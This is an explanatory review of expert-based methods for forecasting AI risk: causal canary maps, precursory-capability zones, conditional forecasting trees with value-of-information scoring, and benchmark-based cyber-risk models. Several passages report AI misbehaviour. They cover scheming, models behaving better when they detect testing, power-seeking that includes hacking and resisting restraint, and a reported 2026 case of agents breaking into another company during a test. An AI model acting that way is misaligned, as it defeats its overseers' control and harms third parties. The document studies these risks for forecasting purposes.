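Finally, they look for the canaries, which are milestones that either have many outgoing arrows or are bottlenecks AI has to get through to reach something important. The method assumes that some abilities unlock many others. For example, Cremer and Whittlestone think that training methods for many-layered neural networks led to unexpectedly fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition.

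### How one disputed arrow can change the choice

The invented map below has six nodes and eight arrows. The event is large-scale manipulation of voters by chatbots.

| Node | Arrows lead to | Outgoing arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering earlier conversations | Working out a voter's views; passing as human; tailoring arguments | 3 |
| Working out a voter's views | Tailoring arguments; choosing whom to target | 2 |
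| Passing as human in long conversations | The event | 1 |
| Tailoring arguments to each voter | The event | 1 |
| Choosing whom to target | The event | 1 |
| Large-scale manipulation (the event) | None | 0 |

Memory has the most outgoing arrows, so it is the canary. It is also a bottleneck, because every other node depends on it directly or indirectly.

Suppose one expert argues that the arrow from memory to working out a voter's views should point the other way, because a chatbot needs to understand someone's views before it can tell what is worth remembering. If the group reverses the arrow, memory has two outgoing arrows and working out views has three. Working out views then becomes both the canary and the bottleneck, although the other seven arrows haven't changed.

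If the group deletes the disputed arrow, the two milestones tie with two arrows each, and it would make sense to monitor both. Cremer and Whittlestone favour a low threshold for canaries because they think it is better to monitor a few unnecessary milestones than to miss an important one. But if the threshold is too low, the experts will be monitoring most of the map, and the method will no longer help them set priorities.

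Counting arrows also treats weak influences the same as strong ones. *Canaries in Technology Mines*, an earlier version of the work for a 2020 workshop, suggested using maps in which each arrow can have a weight. If memory's three arrows each had a weight of 0.2 and the two arrows from working out views each had a weight of 0.8, the totals would be 0.6 and 1.6. The second milestone would then be the better canary even on the original map. Cremer and Whittlestone did not assign weights to their own map.

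### The two illustrations

Cremer and Whittlestone's first illustration also concerned manipulating voters, but it was hypothetical, and they consulted no experts for it. They suggested interviewing people who run online political campaigns, including those who operate fake accounts, because such people know what still limits their influence, though they may have good reasons not to share it. For the example, Cremer and Whittlestone assumed that the main limit was chatbots' poor command of language, since people often end a conversation when they realise they are talking to a bot.

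A workshop of language-processing researchers, linguists and evolutionary biologists would then map the milestones towards better chatbots. The only canary Cremer and Whittlestone named, as an example, was sentiment analysis (detecting opinions and emotions in text). It would have been a poor choice, because companies were already selling sentiment analysis software in 2021.

The second illustration was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as AI that performs as well as an average adult on the key cognitive measures required for economically relevant tasks. They used interviews Cremer had conducted with 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020. According to Cremer and Whittlestone, 14 specialised in machine learning or other computer science, and the rest came from fields such as philosophy, psychology, neuroscience and animal cognition. Cremer asked them what they saw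 as the biggest limitations of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies nearly all modern AI.

Their answers produced a list of 34 milestones. Cremer and Whittlestone then drew the map themselves, without a panel, and chose three canaries from it:

- **Abstract representations:** the ability to break inputs down into separate, reusable concepts. They thought this underpinned grammar, mathematical reasoning and flexible memory, among other abilities.
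- **Flexible memory:** the ability to store, recognise and reuse knowledge. They expected this to help AI learn continuously and reinterpret old information.
- **Positing unobservables:** the ability to use concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or a person's intentions.

They gave reasons for the arrows around flexible memory. For example, an AI system whose actions are rewarded only after a long delay needs to remember what it did.

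The workshop version used the same interviews but had only the first two canaries, so the third must have come from a change in how Cremer and Whittlestone drew or read the map.

### How the milestones compare with AI in 2026

The interviews ended shortly before OpenAI released GPT-3, the language model that made the benefits of scale widely known. The table gives only a rough assessment of some of the milestones, because Cremer and Whittlestone defined them but gave no tests for whether they had been reached.

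| Milestone | Meaning | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Constructing and analysing grammatical sentences | Met |
| Reading comprehension | Following themes and characters in long texts | Largely met |
| Visual question answering | Answering open-ended questions about images | Largely met |
| Mathematical reasoning | Finding proofs and following logical deductions | Largely met |
| Efficient learning | Learning from small amounts of data | Largely bypassed |
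| Continual learning | Learning continuously from new data | Largely bypassed |
| The three canaries | As described above | Too vague to judge |
| Conscious perception | Experiencing the world from a first-person perspective | No agreed test |

Mathematics is one of the clearer cases. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote proofs that reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

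Companies mostly avoided the need for efficient learning by training models on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Models have also arguably met this milestone, since a trained model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. Most models stop learning when their training ends, but they can work around this by searching the web or reading notes they wrote earlier.

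It is hard to say whether models have flexible memory. They have had a form of it for years if their notes and the text they are working on count as memory, but most still lack it if the model itself must change with experience. Epoch AI's early results with a complex board game suggested that models struggle to learn from experience.

Under the stricter definition, AI made great progress on long software tasks without first reaching a canary that was supposed to help with them. That doesn't quite refute the map, because an arrow means only that progress on one milestone makes progress on another more likely. Under the looser definition, the arrow may have been right, but nobody could have said when AI reached the canary. Either way, the canary was of little use as a warning. It could still become useful if someone defined a test for it, because a model that learned reliably from experience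 might well improve quickly at many kinds of work.

The other two canaries have the same problem. Models can discuss people's intentions and do advanced mathematics, but researchers disagree about what kind of internal representations these abilities require.

### The case for expert causal maps

Like other kinds of expert review, the method needs no past outcomes, so people can use it for catastrophes that have never happened.

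The map also makes the experts' reasons explicit. Cremer and Whittlestone point out that surveys of AI timelines show that experts disagree, but not why or what would change their minds. Each arrow on the map is a specific claim that others can dispute or investigate. For example, researchers could check whether better memory improves performance on tasks with delayed rewards.

Cremer and Whittlestone accept that a wrong map could waste resources and draw attention away from more important developments. They argue that the realistic alternative is for each scholar to make an ad hoc guess, which they expect to be wrong more often. This is plausible, but they had no evidence that the maps would be more accurate.

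### The case against

The map relies on abilities arriving in some order, with enough time between them to act. But when companies trained larger models on more data, many abilities improved together, as the strong common factor in benchmark scores suggests. When one general improvement lets models reach most of the milestones at once, the arrows between them provide little warning. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that very rapid progress might follow a canary, and suggest adding time estimates to the maps.

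The results also depend on who takes part. Cremer and Whittlestone warn that machine learning researchers may overrate the areas they work on, while people from other fields may not know what current systems can do. A larger, more varied group might correct some of these errors but would find it harder to agree on a map. The question put to the experts matters too. Asking about the limitations of deep learning produces a list of missing abilities, even though some of the experts thought existing methods might reach HLMI with enough scale.

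Another risk is that publishing a good map of what AI lacks could speed up the progress that people want to monitor, because the map is also a list of promising research projects. Most economic indicators don't carry this risk. Cremer and Whittlestone recommend caution because of it, though they think the benefits of preparing in advance are probably greater.

The most serious weakness is that nobody knows how accurate the method is. Cremer and Whittlestone called it a prototype and said people could learn its accuracy only by using it and tracking its predictions. They still left that test to future work when they republished the paper as a book chapter (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024). There seems to be no published study in which a panel completed all three steps and researchers then checked the canaries against events.

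### The 2020 Delphi study

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked experts the broader question of how researchers should forecast AI. They used a version of the Delphi method and invited 32 people, of whom 15 took part. The participants proposed research questions and forecasting methods, and 12 of them then rated the proposals from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. The table shows some of the average ratings.

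| Proposal | Importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Combining statistical methods and judgement | 4.52 | 3.78 |
| Extrapolating trends | 4.07 | 4.40 |
| Statistical modelling | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| Delphi method | 3.69 | 4.29 |
| Forecasting tournaments | 2.99 | 3.93 |
| Finding the most useful indicators | 4.10 | 3.89 |
| Identifying plausible paths to transformative AI | 4.20 | 2.83 |

The experts rated statistical modelling as slightly more important than the average method, but they rated combining statistics with judgement highest. Only five to nine people rated the importance of each of these proposals, so small differences mean little.

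The low feasibility rating in the last row is relevant to canaries because causal maps are meant to identify such paths. By contrast, the experts thought that finding useful indicators was more feasible than most of the research questions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues were less optimistic. They thought it was easy to extrapolate a trend but hard to find an indicator that has enough data and also gives decision-makers important information.

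That description fits the problem with the HLMI canaries well. Flexible memory would matter a great deal if the map were right, but there was no series of measurements of it to extrapolate.

### Precursory capabilities

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has proposed a more direct ordering. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) recommend breaking each dangerous capability down into "precursory capabilities" and arranging these in zones that lead up to a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards.

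Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) describes precursors as "but for" skills, meaning that a model could not perform the dangerous action without them. For example, a model that can't tell when people are testing it can't deliberately behave better during tests. Calling a skill necessary is a stronger claim than drawing an arrow from it on Cremer and Whittlestone's map, so it is easier to refute. A single model that performed the dangerous action without the skill would disprove it.

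If a precursor is necessary and evaluators can detect it reliably, no model will cross the red line without showing it. But there could be many false alarms, because a model may have one necessary skill and lack the others. Almost every modern model would show basic precursors, such as understanding instructions. The last missing skill would give far fewer false alarms, but it might appear too late for anyone to respond. Arranging the precursors in zones is a reasonable way to handle this trade-off, because developers can take stronger precautions as a model gets closer to the red line.

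Late reporting can also use up the lead time. Pistillo and Stix note that OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 but did not publish its system card, the document describing its safety tests, until August. They want developers to tell government AI safety institutes about precursory capabilities as soon as they find them, and always before release. The institutes would protect the information more strictly as models approached the red line.

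Apollo Research gave an example of such an ordering for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, but described the example as illustrative. Its claim that zones would provide clearer early warning is therefore as untested as the canaries method. In June 2026 Apollo Research published another map, which traces pathways from the use of AI in AI research to people losing control of AI.

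### More concrete milestones

Experts have since named milestones that would be easier to check. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which AI researchers said what evidence would considerably change their views. The topic came up in 22 of the transcripts. Coding ability was the most common answer, with eight mentions, and several people referred to METR's time horizons of 30 minutes, one hour or 40 hours. Three answers concerned how much AI increases researchers' productivity, and one person suggested a tenfold increase as the milestone. Two people said they would watch for companies keeping their best models for internal use.

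A time horizon of 40 hours is a much clearer milestone than flexible memory, although METR would need longer tasks to confirm it. A tenfold productivity gain is harder to measure, and AI research would already have sped up by the time anyone observed it. A panel could start the canaries method with answers like these, but would still have to work out which milestones come early enough to leave time to respond.

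## Conditional trees: experts propose questions and forecasters score them

Cremer and Whittlestone asked experts which milestones mattered most, but had no way to measure how much each one mattered. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to add such a measure. Its researchers ask experts to name events that would change their minds about a distant outcome. Forecasters then estimate how likely each event is and how much it would shift their own forecasts, and a formula converts their answers into a score.

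In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) applied this method to the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They defined AI-caused extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause.

### From interviews to questions

The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and its risks and three superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate probability estimates. They found the experts through their funders and contacts, and the group was not representative. Thirteen of the 21 put the chance of extinction above 10 percent, and only one put it below 1 percent.

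Each interview took about an hour. Interviewees first estimated the chance of extinction. They then suggested events that were at least 10 percent likely to happen by an early date, usually 2030, and that would raise their estimate a lot. They picked the best one and gave a new estimate that assumed it had happened. They usually did the same for two later dates. The result was a conditional tree, a branching diagram of events in which the probability of extinction changes from branch to branch. An event on the tree doesn't have to cause extinction, as long as it would change the forecast.

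Most of the experts' suggestions were too vague to check, so a separate team turned them into precise questions. For example, one expert imagined AI systems locking many people out of an important part of life. The team's question resolves as "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any of several things, such as preventing 5 percent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. This is far easier to check than whether AI has "flexible memory".

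This produced 75 questions, too many to study carefully. Eight superforecasters answered all of them, spending about a minute on each. Five of the researchers' colleagues and collaborators, who knew the concerned experts' views well, ranked the questions on the experts' behalf. They were poor stand-ins, and for the questions about 2030 their rankings tended to be the reverse of the scores that experts later gave.

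In the main surveys, the same eight superforecasters scored 13 questions from the interviews and, for comparison, 10 AI questions with many participants on the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold. They spent about 20 minutes on each question. Eleven experts also took part, but each answered only a few questions.

### How the score works

Let U be the ultimate outcome, here extinction, and c the event in the question. A forecaster gives three probabilities: P(U), P(c) and P(U|c), the chance of extinction if the event happens. These determine the chance of extinction if it doesn't happen:

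P(U|¬c) = (P(U) − P(c) × P(U|c)) / (1 − P(c))

The value of information (VOI) is how far the forecaster expects the answer to shift their forecast of U. McCaslin and colleagues measure a shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. For a forecast that moves from p to q, it is:

KL(q‖p) = q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

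This is zero if the forecast stays the same and grows as q moves away from p. The VOI is the average of the two possible shifts, weighted by how likely each is:

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c)‖P(U)) + P(¬c) × KL(P(U|¬c)‖P(U))

People who are almost certain about U have little left to learn, so their VOI is low for every question. To make people comparable, McCaslin and colleagues divide the VOI by its maximum, which is what the forecaster would gain by learning the answer to U itself. This maximum is called the entropy of U:

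H(U) = −P(U) × ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × ln(1 − P(U))

standardised score = VOI / H(U)

A score of 100 percent means that the question would settle the matter, and 0 means that it would tell the forecaster nothing.

The invented example below shows how three events would score for a forecaster who starts with a 1 percent chance of extinction.

| Event | Chance of the event | Extinction risk if it happens | Extinction risk if it doesn't | Score |
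|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shocking and extremely unlikely | 0.01% | 50% | 0.995% | 0.3% |
| Mildly worrying and fairly likely | 30% | 2% | 0.57% | 3.5% |
| Shocking and unlikely | 0.5% | 50% | 0.75% | 15% |

The event in the top row would raise the forecast from 1 to 50 percent, a divergence of 1.61. But it has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, so it contributes 0.00016 to the VOI. If it doesn't happen, the forecast hardly changes, which adds almost nothing. Dividing 0.00016 by the forecast's entropy, 0.056, gives about 0.3 percent.

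The mildly worrying event has divergences of only 0.0039 if it happens and 0.0011 if it doesn't. But both outcomes are reasonably likely, so the VOI is 0.3 × 0.0039 + 0.7 × 0.0011, or about 0.0019. This gives a score of 3.5 percent, about 12 times as high.

The bottom row shows that an unlikely event can still score well if the shift is large enough. In the study, one superforecaster thought there was only a 0.5 percent chance that AI systems would lock many people out of voting, their bank accounts or similar parts of life by 2030. But if that happened, this person's estimate of the chance of extinction would rise from 0.1 to 10 percent. The formula gives these answers a score of 25 percent, the highest for anyone's answers to this question.

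### Tree questions against popular questions

Nine of the 13 tree questions scored higher with the superforecasters than all 10 popular questions. Among questions that resolve by about 2030, the tree questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025; a difference this large would arise about one time in 40 if there were no real difference). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but the scores varied so much that this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

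The best popular question, which scored 0.28 percent, asked whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the main technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI. Two others, about AI-generated films and language models playing chess, scored 0.00 percent. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that these low scores are not very surprising. People on forecasting websites often choose questions that interest them in their own right, and the websites don't select questions for what they reveal about extinction.

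The comparison is also uneven, because most of the 13 tree questions had done well in the quick round, either with the superforecasters or with the colleagues standing in for experts, while the popular questions had not been screened this way. Two exceptions, which the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half of the rankings, scored 0.02 and 0.26 percent, within the range of the popular questions. This suggests that screening may explain much of the tree questions' advantage. The researchers had collected 265 existing questions, mostly from the two websites, and the best of these might have done much better than the most popular ones.

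The high averages also depend heavily on individual answers. The question about AI systems locking people out scored 3.55 percent on average, but without one person's score of 25 percent, the average would be about 0.5 percent. Using the lower figure would shrink the advantage of the tree questions for 2030 by about a third. No two questions in the main survey differed by a statistically significant amount, so the order of the top questions means little.

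The scores weren't stable either. The superforecasters had answered most of the same questions in the quick round two months earlier. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between a person's scores in the two rounds was 0.03. In the quick round, every superforecaster gave a score of zero to the question of whether revenue from deep learning would double every two years, but in the main survey it ranked second for 2030. More careful thought and changes in wording may explain part of this, but a good measure should be steadier.

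The correlation for the later questions was 0.99. One person probably raised it a lot by giving the top question a very high score both times, since the correlations for the lower-scoring questions were only 0.1 to 0.4.

### What experts and superforecasters valued

The experts in the survey put the chance of extinction at 16.8 percent on average, while the superforecasters put it at 0.25 percent. The table shows how the two groups scored some of the questions. "Aligned" AI reliably pursues the goals its developers intend, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that does well on hard tests in many subjects.

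| Question | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI locks many people out of voting, bank accounts, travel or housing | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an AI system that seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
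| Specialists think extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI spending is high, alignment is hard and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI matches graduate students in a broad exam (popular question) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

Both groups learned something from questions about concrete harm, but the experts put much more weight on alignment. The experts also found the later questions (average score 5.9 percent) more informative than those for 2030 (0.63 percent).

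The groups even disagreed about whether some events should raise or lower the estimated risk of extinction. If there were still no aligned AGI in 2070, the experts would raise their estimates by about half on average, while the superforecasters would lower theirs by about a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that there would be no AGI at all. Combining indicators in an equal-weight model like Dawes's requires people to agree on the direction of each one.

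The study can't show whether these differences come from expertise or from prior beliefs about AI. Every superforecaster thought extinction was unlikely and nearly every expert was worried about it, so there was no group of sceptical experts or worried superforecasters to compare. Only four to six experts answered each question.

The institute found a similar pattern in another project, in which 22 forecasters and experts worked together to understand why they disagreed about AI risk (Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). In both projects, the less worried participants tended to value questions about concrete harm. But the same eight superforecasters took part in both, so the second result doesn't independently confirm the first.

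### Informative to whom, and how early?

A high score means that forecasters expect the answer to a question to change their opinions. It measures a gain in accuracy only if they are right about how the event and the outcome are related. In the 1870s the economist William Stanley Jevons came to believe that sunspots drove the business cycle. He would have given a high score to a question about the next year's sunspots, even though it would have been a poor indicator of recessions.

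McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on this. Most studies of forecasters' accuracy cover questions that resolve within two years, whereas these questions resolve between 2027 and 2100. There is also little research on whether people's conditional forecasts are accurate.

The score also doesn't account for lead time. The top question asks whether AI will kill more than a million people by 2050 and whether experts will then judge the world's response to be ineffective. The superforecasters gave this a 6 percent chance, and it would understandably change their minds if it happened. But it would be a poor early warning, because it is itself one of the disasters people want to be warned about. The formula tends to favour events close to the final outcome, so anyone using it to choose leading indicators should set a minimum lead time first.

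Individual scores also don't show how much two questions overlap. To find out, the researchers asked the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of "yes" and "no" for four of the top questions, and seven replied. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction would rise to 10.7 times its starting value if all four events happened, and fall to 0.3 times that value if none did. The starting value was 0.94 percent, up from 0.25 percent earlier, because two of the seven had revised their estimates.

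The study therefore provides some evidence that interviewing experts and then scoring their questions finds more informative questions than choosing them by popularity. It does not show whether this method beats statistical screening, because McCaslin and colleagues did not include any statistically screened indicators. A fair comparison would need a target with past data, such as yearly losses from cybercrime. Researchers could then compare how well indicators chosen by experts and indicators selected by a statistical rule predicted that target over the next few years.

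### When stated updates don't add up

Conditional forecasts have to obey the rules of probability. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent, the chance of some event at 20 percent, and the risk of extinction if that event happens at 10 percent. The chance that the event happens and extinction follows is then 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percent, which is more than the 1 percent they gave for extinction overall. The survey software checked for this mistake and asked people to revise their answers. McCaslin and colleagues report that forecasters often struggled at first to give consistent forecasts.

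A forecaster can pass this check without having thought about both possible answers, because the researchers calculated the risk if the event doesn't happen instead of asking for it. If asked, a person might give the event a 20 percent chance and put the risk at 1 percent overall, 3 percent if the event happens, and 1 percent if it doesn't. The last two figures imply an overall risk of 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.4 percent, rather than 1. Asking for all four probabilities takes longer but reveals such conflicts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *voivod*, a software package for these calculations, has a separate function for people who give all four.

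A conflict can be useful if it prompts someone to revise their reasoning. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes using conditional forecasts this way, to bring out and refine the models experts already have in their heads.

Groups can be inconsistent too. In May 2026, traders on Manifold put the chance of extinction at 13 percent if AI locked many people out by 2030 and 5 percent if it didn't, and at 8 percent if deep learning revenue kept doubling and 4 percent if it didn't. An overall forecast has to lie between the two figures in each pair, so between 5 and 8 percent. But they put the chance at 13 percent if developers didn't shut down a power-seeking AI system by 2050. For that to be consistent, extinction would have to be less likely if developers did shut one down, whereas both groups in the 2024 study considered it more likely. Perhaps the traders see a shutdown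 as a sign that developers are in control, or they may have set each forecast without looking at the others.

Once questions resolve, researchers can check whether people change their forecasts as they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying the participants again from 2030. If AI prevents many people from voting, the superforecaster who said they would go from 0.1 to 10 percent should then forecast about 10 percent. Other news will have arrived in the meantime, so it would be better to ask for new forecasts shortly before and after each question resolves.

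This would test whether people understand their own opinions. Researchers need observable outcomes to test whether those opinions are right. Even then, if an event never occurs, they can't score forecasts of what would have followed it.

### Later forecasts and the experts' record

The institute has since asked larger groups for conditional forecasts. In May and June 2026 it surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about the effects of slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

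According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent after slow AI progress and 10 percent after rapid progress. A catastrophe means that more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. If the two scenarios were equally likely and the only possibilities, a question about which one will occur would score about 7 percent on the scale used in the 2024 study. This rough figure suggests that the pace of AI progress is among the most informative things these experts could learn.

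Experts and superforecasters were much closer on smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent. So the two groups can expect the same warning signs and still disagree about what those signs mean for human survival.

Some of the new forecasts are easier to check than those about extinction. The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 after slow AI progress and $70 billion after rapid progress, compared with nearly $21 billion in 2025. If AI progress is close to either scenario, researchers will be able to compare that scenario's forecast with the actual losses.

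Forecasters' record on AI progress so far is discouraging. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, the median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. AI models reached that standard in 2025. The institute has also found evidence that its current expert panel underestimated progress on benchmarks.

Such errors affect the scores directly. A forecaster who thinks a capability has a 1 percent chance of arriving by 2030 will usually give a low score to a question about it. If the real chance is 40 percent, the question may deserve a much higher place on the list. The superforecasters were further off than the experts about the Olympiad, and the headline result of the 2024 study is based entirely on superforecasters' scores. But people can be wrong about how soon AI will reach a milestone and still be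 right about how dangerous it would be.

The method is also labor-intensive. It took more than 20 interviews and a team of question writers, and the experts were much less keen to score questions than to suggest them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews and fewer questions, possibly with help from language models. They also put several of the best questions on public forecasting websites, including Metaculus, where *Conditional Trees* (2024) is due to stay open until 2100.

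### The power-seeking question and the incidents of 2026

One of these questions may already have an answer. It resolves as "yes" if, by 2050, an AI system that cost at least $5 million to develop shows power-seeking behaviour and its developers then try to disable or destroy it. Such behaviour includes hacking, acquiring a lot of computing power and resisting restraint, as long as the system acts autonomously.

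In the study, the superforecasters gave this a 38 percent chance on average and the experts 54 percent. Public forecasts on the question *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* were higher, at 70 percent on Metaculus in October 2024, with only 12 forecasters, and 66 percent on Manifold in May 2025.

Both forecasts came before the incidents of 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, according to reports OpenAI and METR published in August. OpenAI then moved to contain the agents. The break-in seems to fit the question's condition about hacking, and the system surely cost more than $5 million. It is less clear that OpenAI tried to disable the system, because a company can stop a group of agents and keep the model that runs them.

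Nobody appears to have ruled publicly on whether this or any other 2026 incident meets the question's conditions. A ruling would be useful because the superforecasters had said that a "yes" would multiply their estimates of extinction risk by 2.4 on average. If the question resolved as "yes", the institute could ask them now whether they had changed their minds, without waiting for 2030. Some might reply that the attack was much less alarming than the event they had imagined, which would mean the precise wording had failed to capture what made the question informative.

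## SaferAI's cyber-risk model: benchmarks chosen by criteria and checked by experts

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, started with existing AI benchmarks, whereas the conditional-trees researchers wrote new questions. It asked experts what models' scores imply about the money people lose to cyberattacks, a harm that is easier to measure than human extinction. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) describes the method.

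SaferAI's cyber-risk model is based on the idea that a benchmark score is only one input to an estimate of risk. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue for this in another SaferAI paper, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. A high score on a hacking test doesn't show how many criminals will use the AI model, whom they will attack or how much their victims will lose.

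### Six steps from a benchmark to an expected loss

The method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. For cyberattacks, the categories gave 560 possible combinations, so the researchers kept only the most important ones.
2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.
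3. Estimate these quantities for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. This is the baseline.
4. Choose key risk indicators, such as benchmark scores, for the quantities.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI model that reached a certain level on the indicator.
6. Combine the estimates in a simulation to get a range of possible yearly losses.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from an amateur who redirects a company's invoice payments to a state that steals missile designs.

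### How they chose the indicators

The researchers used benchmarks as indicators because they are cheap and the same benchmark can be run on many models. They also considered red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model behave harmfully, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. Both provide richer evidence, but they are expensive, and each result applies to one model, which newer ones soon replace. Reports of real incidents were too scarce to use.

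Murray and colleagues set six requirements for a benchmark.

| Requirement | How they apply it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unsaturated | The best models score well below the maximum | A saturated benchmark can't tell models apart |
| Accepted by researchers | Many citations, or a place on influential leaderboards | They take this as a sign that the benchmark is well made |
| Relevant to the risk | The tasks match what attackers do in the scenario | The score should be evidence about that activity |
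| Fixed scoring | No AI model grades the answers | A change of grader would make old and new scores incomparable |
| Realistic, self-contained tasks | A few substantial tasks, not many multiple-choice questions | Experts can consider what solving one task implies |
| Rankable difficulty | A model that solves a hard task should also solve the easier ones | One task can then represent a level of ability |

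They regard the requirements on scoring, task type and ranking as simplifications that later work could relax.

The researchers considered 24 benchmarks for the cyber models and used two. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that people had reported for a reward. The researchers rejected most of the others for using multiple-choice questions or AI graders, which they had ruled out partly to make the experts' work easier.

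Cybench's tasks were easy to rank because the benchmark records how long the fastest human team took on each one. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the researchers had a language model rank its tasks in four ways, such as by repeatedly picking the easiest one left. They combined the four lists with a Borda count, which gives each task points for its position in every list. The researchers forbid AI graders, but the AI ranking doesn't make the scores of different models incomparable, because they rank the tasks only once.

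For each quantity in the model, SaferAI's researchers choose the benchmark with the most tasks relevant to that step of the attack. They generally use Cybench for steps that involve cryptography or creative use of tools, and BountyBench for steps that exploit flaws in working systems. Domain experts check that the tasks are relevant before anyone makes estimates. An expert also ranks some of the tasks by difficulty, so that the researchers can compare the expert's ranking with the automatic one.

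These checks can't fill gaps in the available benchmarks. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that neither benchmark tests social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access or money. Yet the phishing scenario had the largest estimated increase in risk from 2025 AI models among the nine scenarios. The reasons given were that AI can write personalised emails and gather information about victims. The estimate may well be right, but it depends mostly on general beliefs about AI and very little on the chosen indicator.

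### From a benchmark task to a probability

A pilot study from earlier in 2025 shows the fifth step in its simplest form. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked how likely a criminal group is to create and install working malware after deceiving someone at a large company with a targeted email. Professional forecasters had put the probability at 25 percent without AI.

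The researchers picked five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 and 330 minutes. For each task, they asked cybersecurity experts to estimate the group's chance of success with help from an AI model that could reliably solve that task but no harder ones. The experts had seven and a half minutes to read about the task and write an estimate. They then discussed one another's answers for five minutes and had two and a half minutes to revise their own. This is a version of the Delphi method in which the experts talk to each other and don't have to agree.

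On average, the experts thought that the models of the time raised the probability from 25 percent to between 30 and 35 percent. They expected a model that saturated Cybench to raise it to between 40 and 65 percent. The evidence is thin because only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded two experts who misunderstood what was asked.

Five tasks give only five points, so the researchers interpolate between them. Suppose the experts' average is 34 percent for a task that takes 123 minutes and 44 percent for one that takes 244 minutes. A straight line between these invented estimates gives about 39 percent for a model whose limit is 180 minutes. The pilot instead used a Bayesian curve, which gives less weight to tasks on which the experts disagreed.

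The December study was more thorough. Nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached worked on a scenario in which a criminal group attacks small and medium-sized companies with ransomware. They made their estimates in their own time, before and after a discussion led by superforecasters. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Each expert estimated ten quantities for each of five tasks, which came to 50 sets of figures per round.

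The experts disagreed much more about numbers of attackers and amounts of damage than about probabilities, perhaps because a probability can't exceed 100 percent. Some answers also looked like mistakes. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

The experts' stated uncertainty was not always a good guide either. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wide range. Murray and colleagues measured how closely the width of each expert's ranges followed the distance of their estimates from the group's average, and found correlations from 0.08 to 0.8. The experts with the lowest correlations were about as confident when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed with it.

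The final step multiplies the quantities together. The invented example below changes only the malware probability.

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 20 |
| Attempts per group per year | 30 | 30 |
| Probability of getting in | 40% | 40% |
| Probability that the malware works | 25% | 35% |
| Probability of reaching valuable data | 40% | 40% |
| Damage per successful attack | $500,000 | $500,000 |
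| **Expected yearly damage** | **$12 million** | **$16.8 million** |

An increase of ten percentage points in one step raises the expected damage by 40 percent. Errors also multiply, so if an expert overestimated all six quantities by a fifth, the total would be about three times the correct value.

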